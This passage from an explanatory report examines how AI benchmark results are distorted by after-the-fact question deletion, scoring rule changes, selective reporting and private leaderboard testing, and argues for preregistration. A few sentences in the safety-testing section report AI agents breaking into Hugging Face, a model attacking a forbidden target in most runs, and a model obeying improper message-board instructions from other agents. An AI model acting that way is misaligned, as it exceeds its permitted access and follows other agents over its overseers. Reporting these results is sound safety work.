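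Deleting questions that have a negative item-total correlation also tends to preserve the existing ranking. Suppose there are only two models. A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and B answers 55, including 20 that A got wrong. Those 20 are the only questions with a negative correlation. Deleting them raises A's score to 75% (60 of 80) and lowers B's to 44% (35 of 80), so A's lead grows from 5 points to 31. The effect is weaker with many models, because no single model determines the correlations, but the deleted questions are still ones on which lower-ranked models did relatively well.

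Ilić and Gignac used this kind of evidence to drop questions from some of their tests, so results from the shortened tests couldn't independently show that the original questions belonged together.

### Audits that start from failures

Recent revisions of real benchmarks differ in how reviewers chose the questions and in whether readers can compare old and new scores.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks taken from reported problems in open-source software. A system passes a task if its code change passes the tests that come with the original fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation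 details, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description had left out.

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. That share is a minimum, since the audit left out the other 362 tasks, but it already exceeds the 5% to 10% estimated earlier on the research group Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*. If all 82 tasks were impossible, no system could score above 83.6%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so faulty tests could explain much of the slowdown.

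Undeserved passes would mostly be among the 362 tasks that the engineers didn't check. OpenAI found signs of some in the results of its GPT-5.2 model, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While solving one of them, the model recalled a parameter from a later release of the software. The tests required this parameter, but the task did not state it. Removing faulty tasks would therefore have removed some of GPT-5.2's successes as well as its failures. OpenAI didn't publish a corrected score, which the one-sided choice of tasks to check could have inflated. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark instead.

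*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) published corrected scores for AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a corrected score of 49. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

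These reversals could only raise the score, because the review began with Astra's apparent mistakes. The results section gives only the corrected score, not the number of reversals. If there were five, for example, Astra's first score was 44 of 50, or 88%.

Even so, the corrected score is probably close to the truth. The contributors had designed nearly all the answers to be hard-to-guess numbers, so a model that got a question wrong would rarely match a wrong solution by accident. The experts who accepted the corrections were admitting their own mistakes. None of the researchers lists an affiliation with OpenAI, and one of the two coordinators works at a competitor, Google DeepMind.

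The detailed results add some further support. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with or without access to the web, also solved 48 of the 49 problems that Astra solved, so at most one of the corrections can rest on Astra's answer alone. Chandra and colleagues investigated Opus's failures as well as Astra's. They explain what Opus got wrong on particular problems, including one where it took its starting data from a published paper instead of the prompt.

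A shared error is still possible, because some of the experts used AI tools when preparing their solutions. The researchers also widened the answer key for two problems after the final runs, to accept different conventions they had seen in the agents' answers. That change can account for at most two of Astra's 49 points.

### Audits of a whole benchmark

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, found errors in about 1 in 20 problems when it reviewed a random subsample a second time. Then, in May 2026, it announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together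 these are 42% of the original 350.

An unlucky sample can't explain the difference between 5% and 42% unless the sample was tiny, so the earlier reviewers probably missed most of the errors. Random sampling prevents reviewers from choosing questions that suit a particular model, but it can't correct for errors they miss.

AI reviewers also miss errors, and they don't all miss the same ones. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compared five AI reviewers on 24 known benchmark flaws. The best reviewer exactly identified 13, and all five together identified 20. An AI reviewer that makes the same mathematical mistake as the answer key probably won't flag it, so FrontierMath may still contain errors that current models also make.

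Epoch AI kept the first version available and, according to posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, recalculated scores for a selection of notable models. Scores rose, but the rankings stayed broadly similar, as would be expected if most of the errors had lowered every model's score by about the same amount. If no one could have earned credit on any of the 147 faulty problems, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the original version.

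Epoch AI didn't recalculate every score at once, so readers have to check which version a score comes from. Comparing an old model's score on the first version with a new model's score on the second would make progress look faster than it was. Outsiders also can't check most of the corrections, because only twelve problems are public. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

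OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. By the time OpenAI audited it, top models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter screened the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), by the software vendor Hyrax, gives the date of the withdrawal as 8 July.

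The audit looked for undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, was weak tests that let incomplete fixes through. If 249 tasks are broken, the top score implies that even more passes were on faulty tasks. A system that passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks has passed 587, and only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of its passes must have been on broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Some of these passes may have come from guessing an unstated requirement correctly or remembering the original fix.

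The number of broken tasks doesn't determine whether a corrected score would be higher or lower. Removing the 249 broken tasks would raise the top system's score to 100% if it had passed every sound task, but lower it to 70% if it had passed every broken one. OpenAI gives no recalculated score that would narrow this range.

The data company Datacurve checked the grader's verdicts on individual attempts instead of counting broken tasks. It found that about a third of the verdicts it reviewed were wrong, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Checking verdicts can reveal both wrong passes and wrong failures, so it suits model comparisons better than a review of failures alone does. But Datacurve had an interest in finding faults, because it published the result alongside its own rival benchmark. OpenAI's audit gives some independent support for the view that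 the grading had serious problems, although a third of tasks is not the same measure as a third of verdicts.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repaired version of the same benchmark. Its creators reviewed all 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the problems that automated audits had flagged and checking the repairs. They tested each repair by blind re-implementation, in which the solver doesn't see the original solution. They repaired 391 tasks, discarded 89 and strengthened the grading of every task, including those that no audit had flagged. A review like this takes more work than deleting suspicious failures, but it gives reviewers much less opportunity to favour one model.

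### Looking for passes that models did not earn

Reviewers can search for undeserved passes without using any model's scores. *Veritas* (2026) describes a way to test graders by giving them answers known to be bad. It covers τ²-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks that change a database. In 33 of the 146 tasks, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted an answer that was nearly right. In another 24, an agent that did nothing passed the check on the final database. The same approach found 6 faulty graders among 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line.

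These counts don't show how many models benefited, since a model may never produce the particular bad answer that the grader accepts. Their advantage is that no one used a favoured model's failures to choose the tasks.

Reviewers can also read the solutions behind correct answers, but the choice of reviewer matters. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI models checked their own and others' solutions for unsound methods. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of the others. The researchers interpret this as mild leniency towards its own work. GPT-5.2's solutions may also have been better, since two other AI auditors flagged only 21.6% of them. In the main comparison, the researchers sensibly did not let models audit their own solutions. Human experts also found defects in about 3% of the sampled questions. Two of these defects made the question impossible, which had made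 a model's work look suspicious.

### Why leaving known errors in place is not the answer

A test with wrong answer keys penalises models for giving right answers, so leaving it unchanged after seeing scores isn't neutral, even though the test is the same for every model. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K in which DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second place. Keeping the old questions would have avoided a result-dependent revision, but it would also have left one of the best models near the bottom of the ranking.

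Error rates like those in FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro make it hard to defend never correcting a benchmark. Developers can make corrections and still show readers how they changed the results. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculates two public leaderboards without the tasks that an audit had flagged. One version drops every flagged task, and the other drops only those with major faults. The submissions stay the same, so any change in the ranking comes from the choice of tasks. The audit used records of models' attempts, so results still influenced which tasks it flagged. But readers can compare both versions with the original leaderboard and see whether a model's position depends on how strict the reviewers were.

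Checking every question may be impractical, but a developer who has reviewed the failures can also check a random sample of the successes. In the example with models A and B, A received credit on 11 faulty questions among its 350 successes. A random sample of 50 successes would have about an 82% chance of including at least one faulty question. If the reviewers found one, they would know that the faults weren't confined to A's failures and that A's score of 72.2% was probably too high.

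## Changing scoring rules, weights and reported subsets after seeing results

There are usually several reasonable ways to put a benchmark's questions to a model, mark its answers and combine the marks, so the same model can get very different scores even if every question is sound and the answer key is right. A developer who chooses among these methods after seeing their effects can raise a score without changing the questions.

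### Choices that move a score

Seven kinds of choice matter most:

- the grader, which may be a program, a person or another AI model, and may or may not give partial credit
- answer parsing, the rule for finding the final answer in a model's output
- the number of attempts, and whether the average or the best one counts
- the prompt, including any worked examples
- the tools a model can use and how long it can reason
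- the weight of each test in a composite score
- the benchmarks, subsets and rival models that appear in the published results

Seven choices with two options each could give one model 2⁷ = 128 different results. A developer who tries a few combinations and publishes the best result has carried out a specification search, even if each combination is defensible. A developer can also widen its lead by putting less effort into its rivals' prompts and settings than into its own.

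The effects can be large. If a model solves a task half the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of solving the task at least once in four attempts. Reasoning effort also affects scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and combines the results in an Intelligence Index, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 with low reasoning effort and 58 with the maximum.

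Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, which lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores are accurate, but readers need to know which harness produced the score they are reading.

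A scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. HealthBench grades answers to medical questions against lists of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore gives scores both with and without an adjustment for length. The adjustment deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters over 2,000 and adds points at the same rate to answers under 2,000.

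| Model | Unadjusted HealthBench score | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 55.8 |

The adjustment moves Astra from third place to first without changing any answers. There is a good reason for the adjustment, and OpenAI used it in earlier system cards, so the company probably didn't choose it to help Astra. But the second column would look the same if a developer had invented the rule after seeing the first.

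### Weights and subsets

A composite score is a weighted average. If dₖ is one model's lead over another on test k, and wₖ is the weight of that test, the overall lead is

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where the weights add up to one. Moving 10% of the weight from a test where a model trails by 10 points to one where it leads by 10 therefore adds 2 points to D.

Six models lead at least one of the nine tests in the October 2026 version of the Intelligence Index. Any of the six could come first overall if a test it leads had enough weight. Sensible weights would rule out most of these results, but not all. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI's composite put Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Someone who cares mainly about programming could reasonably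 choose weights that put Fable first.

The index also uses only part of CritPt v2, a test with 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. This makes sense if the aim is to separate the best models, but it magnifies the differences between them. Astra scored 72% on the other 40 questions and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both solved all 30 omitted questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, so the omission would have widened Astra's lead from about 6 points to 11.

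### The arithmetic of selective reporting

Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on ten benchmarks, and the difference between their scores on each benchmark varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The model's expected average lead is zero if the developer publishes all ten results, but about 1.5 points if it publishes only the five most favourable.

Among ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the five largest have expected values of 1.54, 1.00, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.12. Their mean is 0.74, and multiplying it by the standard deviation of 2 gives 1.48 points.

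| Benchmarks shown (out of 10) | Expected average lead | Chance that all those shown favour the developer | Same chance if chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.9 points | 17% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 62% | 3% |
| 3 | 2.1 points | 95% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 3.1 points | 99.9% | 50% |

Equal models would produce five wins out of five 62% of the time, not the 3% that a reader might calculate. A significance test on the five results would be just as misleading. The average of five benchmarks chosen in advance has a standard error of 2/√5, or 0.89 points, so a lead of 1.48 points is about 1.65 standard errors, right at the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. About half of these comparisons between equal models would pass the test.

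Testing both models again on new questions would expose a lead that came only from chance, but not one that came from real differences in what the models are good at. Suppose the two models are equal on average, but their true differences vary across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points. The five most favourable benchmarks would show an expected lead of 0.74 × √(5² + 2²), or 4.0 points. About 3.4 of these points would reappear on new questions from the same five benchmarks, even though the developer's claim to have the better model overall would still be wrong.

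### What developers choose to highlight

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers mentioned when announcing models in 2025. They read the main announcements for 139 releases, but not the technical papers or model cards, and 112 of the releases highlighted at least one benchmark. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. Even the most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

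These figures show that announcements are hard to compare, but not that developers chose benchmarks after seeing the results, because the data contain only what developers published. Baack and colleagues think developers probably ran more benchmarks than they highlighted, but counting the omitted results would require the developers' internal records.

The variety also has innocent causes. The releases include models for images, audio and video as well as text, which need different tests. About 28% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for some of the releases. Still, the variety makes selective reporting easy to hide, whereas readers would notice a missing benchmark if every developer reported the same ten.

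Developers also differ in what they say a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. Others called it a test of reasoning or of a model's ability to act as an agent, and xAI switched its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A developer can relabel a benchmark to present a good programming score as evidence for a broader claim.

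### A revised index after a disputed ranking

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it the world's most intelligent model in *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The original Artificial Analysis text, which Willison quotes, put this 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Some people took the result as a reason to distrust the index. 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, describes the criticism and notes that the South Korean government had used the index in evaluating domestic AI models.

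On 4 September Artificial Analysis released version 4.2. It added two tests of professional work, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that no longer separated the top models. It doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, to 40%. It also changed some of the grading. For example, slow but correct programs would no longer fail one of the coding tests. Within days it released version 4.3, which introduced a harder version of the command-line test Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with a broader one on business workflows. By 9 September the Artificial Analysis article on Astra described it as tied for first place.

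| Index version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (3 September) | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.3 (by 9 September) | 53 | 53 | 47 |

All three scores fell because the new tests were harder, but Astra gained 5 points relative to Fable and 6 relative to Sol. Astra beat Sol by 19.2 points on the new Terminal-Bench, which has a tenth of the total weight and so contributes about 1.9 points to Astra's overall lead.

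Artificial Analysis said it had been working on version 5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major releases. It said it brought some changes forward because AI was advancing quickly and it wanted harder, more realistic tests that developers couldn't easily game, and that each change stood on its own merits. Some evidence supports this account. The company had already made a minor revision on 6 August, which it said left the same models at the top. One of the tests it added in September, AA-Briefcase, favoured Fable over Astra. When version 5 arrived in October, Opus 5.5 came first with 58 and Astra second with 57.

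Even so, the company knew Astra's scores when it chose the order and timing of its planned changes. It had kept the index stable through earlier releases but revised it the day after this one. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have waited if Astra had come first under the old version. The tie is therefore weaker evidence that Astra matches Fable than a tie on an index settled before the release would have been. Epoch AI's composite provides some independent evidence that the two models are close.

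Artificial Analysis made the revision easy to examine. It rescored earlier models on the new tests, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the grader, number of runs, tools and weight for each test in the current version. Readers can work out how the ranking would change under other weights, but they can't safely compare scores across versions. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. The new version contains different tests, so this doesn't mean that open models fell 9 points further behind. For comparisons over time, the company introduced a separate Progress Index.

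### The changing figures on OpenAI's Astra page

OpenAI's announcement of Astra also changed after publication. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page. OpenAI first published it shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, took it down and put it back with different numbers. Some of those numbers had changed again by the time the article appeared the next day.

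| Result | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so changes to Fable's score moved Astra's lead from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6. Not every change helped Astra. OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a medical test, and Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It later considered reversing the change to Sol's score because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't use.

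An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the particular run. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, said late changes are common because settings are often still changing in the last days before a release. He wanted companies to report what they had changed. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that rerunning tests under different conditions takes little time and is good for marketing.

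Reuel and Hardy also complained that OpenAI had not given the number of questions in its hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't judge whether noise explains the change. Two independent runs of a 200-question test could easily differ by 2.2 points, the gap between 4.2% and 2%, but chance would almost never produce that gap with 5,000 questions. The rates for Astra and Sol also fell and rose together, which looks more like a change in the grader or settings than separate random errors.

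OpenAI could have described the revision as making Astra's advantage either smaller or much larger, depending on whether it compared the two models' rates by difference or by ratio. Both rates fell, and the difference between them shrank from 8.0 points to 7.4, but Sol's rate went from 2.9 times Astra's to 4.7 times.

Each score on the page was labelled as the model's highest at any reasoning effort. This rule is clear, but it selects the best of several results. If a model did equally well at five effort levels and chance gave each score a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would be about 1.2 points too high on average. The bias is smaller when one effort level is clearly the best, as the highest level often is.

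OpenAI handled later corrections to the system card better. For instance, a dated log records that on 22 September OpenAI changed Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly. The log entry doesn't give the old scores, so readers can't tell from the entry how much the scores changed.

### When a low score is the welcome result

Developers want high scores on most tests, but low rates of hallucination and dangerous behaviour, so a choice that makes a model look better on a capability test can make it look worse on a safety test. For example, allowing more attempts raises both the capability score and the safety failure rate. If an attack works 1% of the time, at least one of 15 independent attempts will work about 14% of the time. In one test of attacks using hidden instructions, OpenAI reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against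 Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. A developer that wanted its model to look safer could report only the rate for a single attempt, or use weaker attacks and a more lenient grader.

The result a developer wants can also depend on its claim. OpenAI presented Astra's 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench as an achievement. A developer arguing that its model was too weak to be dangerous would prefer a low score on the same test and have little reason to look for better prompts or tools.

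Safety tests often include prompts that earlier models handled badly, which favours newer models. Suppose two equally safe models each mishandle 100 of 1,000 prompts, with 50 of these in common. If a developer builds a test from the old model's 100 failures, the old model will fail all of them and the new one only 50, so the new model will look twice as safe. OpenAI built some of its safety tests around cases where its existing models gave poor responses. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, and says its earlier models are expected to score lower on one set of attacks because the attacks were designed to defeat them.

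This kind of selection is unlikely to explain all of Astra's improvement. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test that places a forbidden target near a very difficult cybersecurity task. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. If Astra were as unsafe as Sol, it would probably have attacked the target at least sometimes. OpenAI's announcement gives Sol's rate as 48% in what appears to be the same test, so even this comparison depends on which runs and settings the company reports.

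Evaluators can also revise a test to search for bad behaviour. OpenAI says it repeatedly revised one test to bring out unwanted communication between AI agents. In the final version, Sol followed improper instructions from a message board in 52% of samples. Revising a test like this is a good way to find out whether a failure can happen. But because OpenAI was trying to produce the failure, the 52% rate is weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

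### Private testing on a public leaderboard

A developer can choose among versions of its model without changing the test or the scoring rule. Forlini recalls that in 2025 Meta denied artificially raising its Llama 4 model's results by testing an internal version, and that Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the benchmark results.

The same release was the most striking example in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test several versions privately and make only one public. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which could help them train models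 to suit its voters.

If 27 versions were equally good and chance gave each rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so choosing the one with the highest rating also tends to give the developer a better model, but the rating overstates the improvement.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it published ratings only for models that developers had released, that any developer could submit more versions, and that some of the paper's data and simulations were wrong. Publishing only the released version's rating prevents a developer from advertising one model with another's score, but the rating is still inflated if it includes the votes that led the developer to choose that version. New votes reduce this inflation. If a version has 3,000 votes from private testing and later receives 9,000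 more, an initial error of 20 points will shrink to about 5.

### Why reusing a test is different from changing it

Private testing is one way of reusing a test, and there is good evidence that reuse often does less damage than it could. For years, researchers chose image classifiers by their scores on the same public test images. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new images for ImageNet, the best-known of these tests, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues thought the new images were probably slightly harder, and found little sign that years of reuse had left researchers wrong about which classifiers were better.

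The size of the test helps explain this. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points, and the best of 100 equally good classifiers would score about 0.5 points above its true accuracy. With 500 questions, as in SWE-bench Verified, the same calculation gives about 5 points. Both figures are rough upper limits, since similar models tend to succeed on the same questions. But many tests of AI agents are even smaller, and the current Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks.

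Language models may also have seen the questions in their training data, so the results for image classifiers may not apply to them. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match the school mathematics test GSM8K. Several families of models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of overfitting. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed publicly available and very easy questions from its factual knowledge test, added new ones and corrected others. Scores fell by a mean of 2 points and a median of 0.6. This is mildly reassuring, but the company changed the difficulty and corrected errors at the same time, and the effects could partly cancel out.

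However, none of this evidence shows that it is safe to change a scoring rule after seeing the results. When a test stays the same, a developer can improve its score only by changing its model or choosing another version, and its rivals face the same questions and rules. Someone who can change the rules can improve a model's ranking without changing the model. For example, the length adjustment in HealthBench moved Astra from third place to first, although its answers stayed the same.

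New questions are also a poor check on a biased scoring rule. A drop in a model's score on new questions can reveal that it memorised the old ones. But if an evaluator chose a grader or a set of weights because it favoured one model, the same rule will tend to favour that model on new questions too.

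## Preregistering an evaluation and the rules for revising it

To show that the results didn't influence a scoring rule, an evaluator has to settle the rule before seeing the scores and give readers a way to check this. Preregistration helps with both. Before knowing any results, the evaluator writes down what to test, how to score it and what to report, then files the document with a service that records the date.

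Medical researchers have registered clinical trials for decades, and psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s, after many of their published findings failed to replicate. According to Bakker, a researcher at Tilburg University, the Open Science Framework's public registry grew from 38 plans in 2012 to 36,675 by the end of 2019.

### What to settle before the first score

Suppose the developer of model A wants to use the 500-question test from the earlier example to show that A is better than model B. The middle column of the table shows a short hypothetical plan that the developer could register.

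| What to settle | Sample entry, 1 March 2027 | Freedom it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | A answers more of these questions correctly than B. The result supports this only if the whole 95% confidence interval for A's lead is above zero. | Picking a weaker claim or an easier cutoff to suit the scores |
| Model versions | The attached release identifiers for A and B, tested 2–9 March | Trying several versions and reporting the best |
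| Items | All 500 questions in version 1.0 | Dropping questions that A failed |
| Scoring rule | Exact match with the version 1.0 answer key, using the attached formatting rules | Changing the grader or accepting borderline answers |
| Prompts and tools | The attached prompt, no tools, and the highest reasoning effort that customers can buy | Tuning A's setup more carefully than B's |
| Number of runs | Four per question for each model | Running the test until A is ahead |
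| Exclusions | Retry server errors twice. Count refusals and unreadable answers as wrong. | Discarding inconvenient answers |
| Primary score | Percentage correct, averaged over all questions and runs | Choosing the most flattering of several averages |
| Everything reported | All runs, both models' scores in all five subjects, and every exclusion | Leaving out bad results |

Some of these entries look like formalities but can change the outcome. Suppose A and B are equally good at the questions and only luck separates them from run to run. If the developer commits to four runs, A has a 50% chance of finishing ahead. If the developer checks the running average after each run and stops as soon as A leads, the chance of being able to report a lead is

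1 − 70/256 = 0.73

where 70/256 is the chance that A is behind at all four checks. Exclusions can have a similar effect. If A answers 350 questions correctly and refuses 25 others, it scores 70.0% when refusals count as wrong and 73.7% when the developer leaves them out.

Writing down the threshold also makes the developer consider whether the test has enough questions. If the models differ on a fifth of the questions in a single run, the standard error of A's lead is about 2 points (√(0.2/500)), so A must lead by about 4 points to meet the threshold. A developer who expects a lead of 2 points needs a test with more questions.

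In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) asks for exact model identifiers and dates of access, because a company can change how a model behaves without changing its name. Vaccaro also asks for the full prompts, since small changes in wording or formatting can alter the results.

A developer who plans to use modification indices can register the search as well. The plan would list the residual covariances the developer may free, the threshold for freeing one, the maximum number of changes and the new sample for testing the final model. The search is still exploratory, but readers can see how large it was.

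### Planning for faults that turn up later

Registering the rules for revision along with the rest of the evaluation lets a developer correct a mistake in the answer key without breaking its plan. Without those rules, the developer would have to either break the plan or report a score that it knows is wrong.

Those rules should first limit the grounds for changing or removing a question. Four grounds cover most of the faults that the audits described earlier found:

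- a calculation, proof or reliable source shows that the answer key is wrong
- the question has several defensible answers and the key accepts only one
- the question leaves out information that a solver needs
- the grader rejects a correct answer or accepts an incorrect one

A low score, a negative correlation with the rest of the test, or a strong model's disagreement with the answer key is reason to inspect a question, but not enough reason to remove it.

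Reviewers should decide without knowing which model failed the question or who would gain from a change. Ideally, they work out the answer themselves before seeing the key or any model's answer. Somebody else has to prepare their list, and it should include questions that the models passed. If the developer can't have all 500 questions reviewed, it can send reviewers every question that at least one model failed, plus a random sample of the rest. Mixing in some questions with known faults would show how many the reviewers miss, which matters because the first reviewers of FrontierMath seem to have missed most of its errors.

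The developer then applies each correction to every model, including rivals and older models, and records it in a dated log. A log entry for the example might look like this:

> Version 1.1 replaced version 1.0 on 12 March 2027. Two reviewers who had not seen any model's answers or scores checked all 500 questions and removed 26 with wrong answer keys. The attached file gives the proof for each. Models A and B each scored 70.0% on version 1.0 and 71.5% on version 1.1.

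The plan should also specify whether the original or the corrected version will decide the claim. The corrected version is usually the better measure, but if A leads on only one version, readers need to know that the claim depends on the disputed questions. The plan should limit repairs too. If reviewers find faults in more than, say, 10% of the questions, the developer could treat the results as exploratory and test the claim on a rebuilt version. The 10% is arbitrary, but OpenAI's engineers judged about a third of SWE-Bench Pro broken, and a test with that many faults can't confirm much.

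When reviewers check every question under these rules, their decisions can't depend on which model benefits, so the correction isn't a result-dependent revision even though it comes after the scores. When they start from the failures of both models, the results still influence which questions they see. This treats A and B alike but can inflate both scores. The random sample of passes gives some idea of how much.

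Developers can plan changes in difficulty the same way. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher registers two rules before a pilot. If accuracy is below 20%, the researcher will lengthen the context by 500 tokens (short pieces of text). If it is above 90%, the researcher will switch to harder items from a reserve set. Artificial Analysis's decision to leave out physics questions that the leading models always solved would raise fewer doubts if the company had published such a rule beforehand.

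### How the proposals differ

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal for preregistration in machine learning in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. The paper covers studies in which researchers train a model to predict an outcome and then report its accuracy on test data. In one of its examples, researchers predict how often people will share a social media post. They can get close to 100% accuracy if they predict only whether a post will reach ten shares, because few do. If they predict the number of shares from the same data, they explain only about 35% of the variation.

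Hofman and colleagues split registration into two phases. Before training, researchers register the question, the data, the measure of success and the models they will compare theirs with. After training but before opening the test data, they register the finished model and any changes to the original plan. This suits work where nobody can specify the model in advance.

The researchers tried the template on six doctoral students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. This was an interview study with no comparison group, so it can't show that registration makes results more accurate, but it does show where people struggle. Several students had to be reminded to commit to one option, and the researchers thought some would otherwise have tried two versions of the problem and kept the better one. Asked what they would do after a disappointing test score,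 three of the six described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result. Two of those three thought they could keep updating their registration.

Vaccaro's template is for experiments that treat AI agents as participants, such as tests of whether they share human biases. These experiments often have no held-out test data, because researchers write the prompts for each experiment. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering, and to separate planned tests from exploration.

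Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration makes little sense for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a good result and hide the search. The best argument on Horton's side is that other people can easily repeat cheap experiments, but in AI evaluation they seldom do, and until that changes Vaccaro has the stronger case. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results in *Evaluation Cards* and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. For 96.5% of results, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

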